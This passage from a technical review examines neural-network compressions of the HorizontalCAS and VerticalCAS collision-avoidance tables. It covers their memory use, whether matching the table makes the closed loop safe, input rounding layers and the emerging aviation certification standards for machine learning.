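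Networks take up most of the memory in the 2021 system, while stored table entries take up most of it in the new vertical system. Christensen and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the earlier study's large networks. But a network with six layers of 50 units, the smaller of the two designs in the table, needs only about 53 kB. The 122 MB figure must therefore cover more than 2,000 such networks or be wrong.

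For HorizontalCAS, the safety nets are about eight times smaller than the score table, and for VerticalCAS they are between five and six times smaller. The tables take up 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB respectively, according to Julian and Kochenderfer. Christensen and colleagues report larger reductions, of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS, because they compare both with the 4 GiB that a table for ACAS X needs.

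An even simpler design would use less memory. The controller rounds every state to a grid point and needs only the best advisory there, so it could store that advisory directly, in one byte per point. This would take 2.15 MB for HorizontalCAS and 36.5 MB for VerticalCAS, and would give exactly the same advice without any networks. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would reduce the vertical list of advisories to about 17 MiB. A network might still save memory on the much larger grids of the full ACAS X systems. Christensen and colleagues present their results as a demonstration of the method and warn against reading them as size estimates for a certified system.

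Storing only the best advisory, whether in a network or a list, also has the drawback of discarding the advisories' scores. ACAS X uses these scores to choose an advisory when there are several intruders, so Julian and Kochenderfer trained their networks on all the scores. Adjusting scores with online costs also requires them, but a simple ban on second reversals does not.

Christensen and colleagues also propose giving the networks the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself, because they suspect that the jump in the angles at 180 degrees makes the horizontal tables harder to learn. This would remove the jump, which may have caused one of Bak and Tran's collisions. It is less clear that the jump limits accuracy, since the final horizontal networks agree with their tables more often than the vertical ones do.

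### Does agreement with the table make the loop safe?

Suppose a safety net and the original table always issue the same advisory when given the same aircraft state and previous advisory. If both systems start from the same state and previous advisory, the aircraft reach the same state a second later, again with the same previous advisory. This repeats every second, so the two systems produce identical trajectories, including any collisions.

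A safety proof for the table would carry over to the safety net in this way, but no such proof exists for these tables. Julian and Kochenderfer expected a reachability analysis would probably fail with the full range of pilot responses that the MDP allows. The advice that conflicted with Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions came from an original table. Sydney Katz and colleagues calculated similar NMAC risks for VerticalCAS and its table.

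The published proof for HorizontalCAS doesn't cover the new safety net. It applies to networks without rounding and to an intruder that flies at 185 ft/s, while the safety net uses 200 ft/s for both aircraft. At equal speeds, the analysis had failed because of false transitions.

Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement because it is part of a standard that the authorities recognise. They also simulate both systems to compare their behaviour, since they consider agreement with the table alone too little assurance for an opaque network. Christensen and colleagues call the table the formal ground truth and claim that their system is correct at every grid point, meaning that it reproduces the table there. Their paper contains no closed-loop analysis.

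Agreement must also hold for every network that the controller can select. Christensen and colleagues checked all 49 networks, which meets this condition for both open-source systems. Damour and colleagues checked only $\tau = 0$. In the encounter that used ten networks, 75 of the 76 decisions used networks for larger values of $\tau$, which their check would not have covered.

Their comparison of lists leaves another gap, even at $\tau = 0$. In a box where the table gives both WL and SL, the network may output WL at a point where the nearest table entry is SL. The next decision then uses a different network, and the two trajectories can separate. This can happen in the 13% of boxes where the table gives more than one advisory. The 2026 design avoids the problem by rounding every state to a grid point.

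Bak and Tran's backward search might provide the missing proof for the table. It only requires running the controller on rounded states, and a table lookup is even easier to run than a network. However, because the table rounds distances and angles, its cells would have curved edges in position space, which would make them harder to handle. If the search succeeded, the result would apply to the table, and also to the safety net as long as both round the state in the same way.

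### Keeping the rounding in flight

Jia and Rinard propose leaving the rounding layer in the controller after the analysis, so that the aircraft uses exactly the function that was checked. The layer adds about 2% to the running time. If its grid includes the table's grid points, the network's output at those points doesn't change.

Rounding can change the advice for states between grid points, and no source measures how this affects safety or alerts in the closed loop. Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues, in which the probability of an NMAC was almost the same whether the table rounded each state to its nearest grid point or networks received the unrounded state. This suggests that rounding does little harm on average if the grid is the original table's, but the evidence is indirect because nobody simulated the same networks with and without the rounding layer.

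Rounding may reduce performance more on other grids. The grid for HorizontalCAS has steps of 9 degrees in both angles, so rounding can change the intruder's direction by 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 13,000 ft, this moves its apparent position by about 1,000 ft, twice the NMAC radius. Bak and Tran use finer steps and expect a small loss of performance, but they don't measure it either.

Rounding makes a controller easier to analyse but does not make it safer. Over the full range of speeds, Bak and Tran's search found paths to collisions in the rounded system too. It proved safety only for restricted speeds, such as ownships flying between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s or the fixed pair of speeds from HorizontalCAS, so the operator would have to observe the speed limits as well as keep the rounding layer. According to Christensen and colleagues, the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, or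 about 1,013 ft/s, which includes almost none of the 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s range. The same limit would exclude the intruders in three of the four printed collisions, the exception being encounter D.

### What certification requires

Bak and Tran think that the rounding layer could help with certification because it makes the controller behave like a large table. Regulators expect manufacturers to show that they developed a system to accepted standards. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, under which developers write down requirements, trace each piece of code back to a requirement, and test until the tests cover both the requirements and the code.

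The existing standards work poorly for a trained network. Its code only multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, so a few test inputs can run every line without showing much about the advice it gives for other inputs. Its behaviour depends on thousands of trained numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Developers also train and retrain a network many times, while the standards are written for work that moves through fixed, documented phases. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have fitted some machine-learning systems, such as one that recognises runway signs, into the ordinary process, but only up to level C, the middle of its five levels of criticality.

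Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are therefore writing a new standard together. Its current numbers are ED-324 and ARP6983 (Aerospace Recommended Practice), though StandICT.eu's *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists it as AS6983. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the draft follows a W-shaped process. The first V covers designing and validating the model, and the second covers implementing and verifying it on the target hardware. Regulators will probably accept the standard as one way to show compliance with their rules.

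EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard until mid-September 2025, and EUROCAE then aimed to publish by the end of that year. The standard is late, and the target is now 31 December 2026. Its title has also changed from a "process standard" for AI to "considerations" for machine learning. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites it as still a draft on 2 October 2026.

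The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also developing guidance. EASA accepted comments on the third version of its AI concept paper until 12 August 2026. EASA (2026) presented this version to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, together with NPA 2025-07, its proposed amendment on trustworthy AI.

Some groups have already tried to fit safety nets to the coming rules. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, built an *assurance case* (a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence) for ACAS Xu. Christensen and colleagues worked from the second version of EASA's concept paper, which includes an objective that requires a measurable bound on how much worse a model performs on new inputs than on its training data. They argue that a safety net meets this objective automatically,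 since it makes no errors at any grid point and the controller uses no other inputs.

They also count the check of every grid point as evidence that the model is stable. This does not follow if "stable" means that small changes in the input have small effects. The check shows which advisory each point receives, and neighbouring points on either side of a decision boundary receive different advisories.

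The objectives they list concern the trained model and its implementation, so a perfect copy of an unsafe table could still meet them. Evidence about the closed loop would have to be part of the argument for the whole system, for which manufacturers use a separate standard, ARP4754A.
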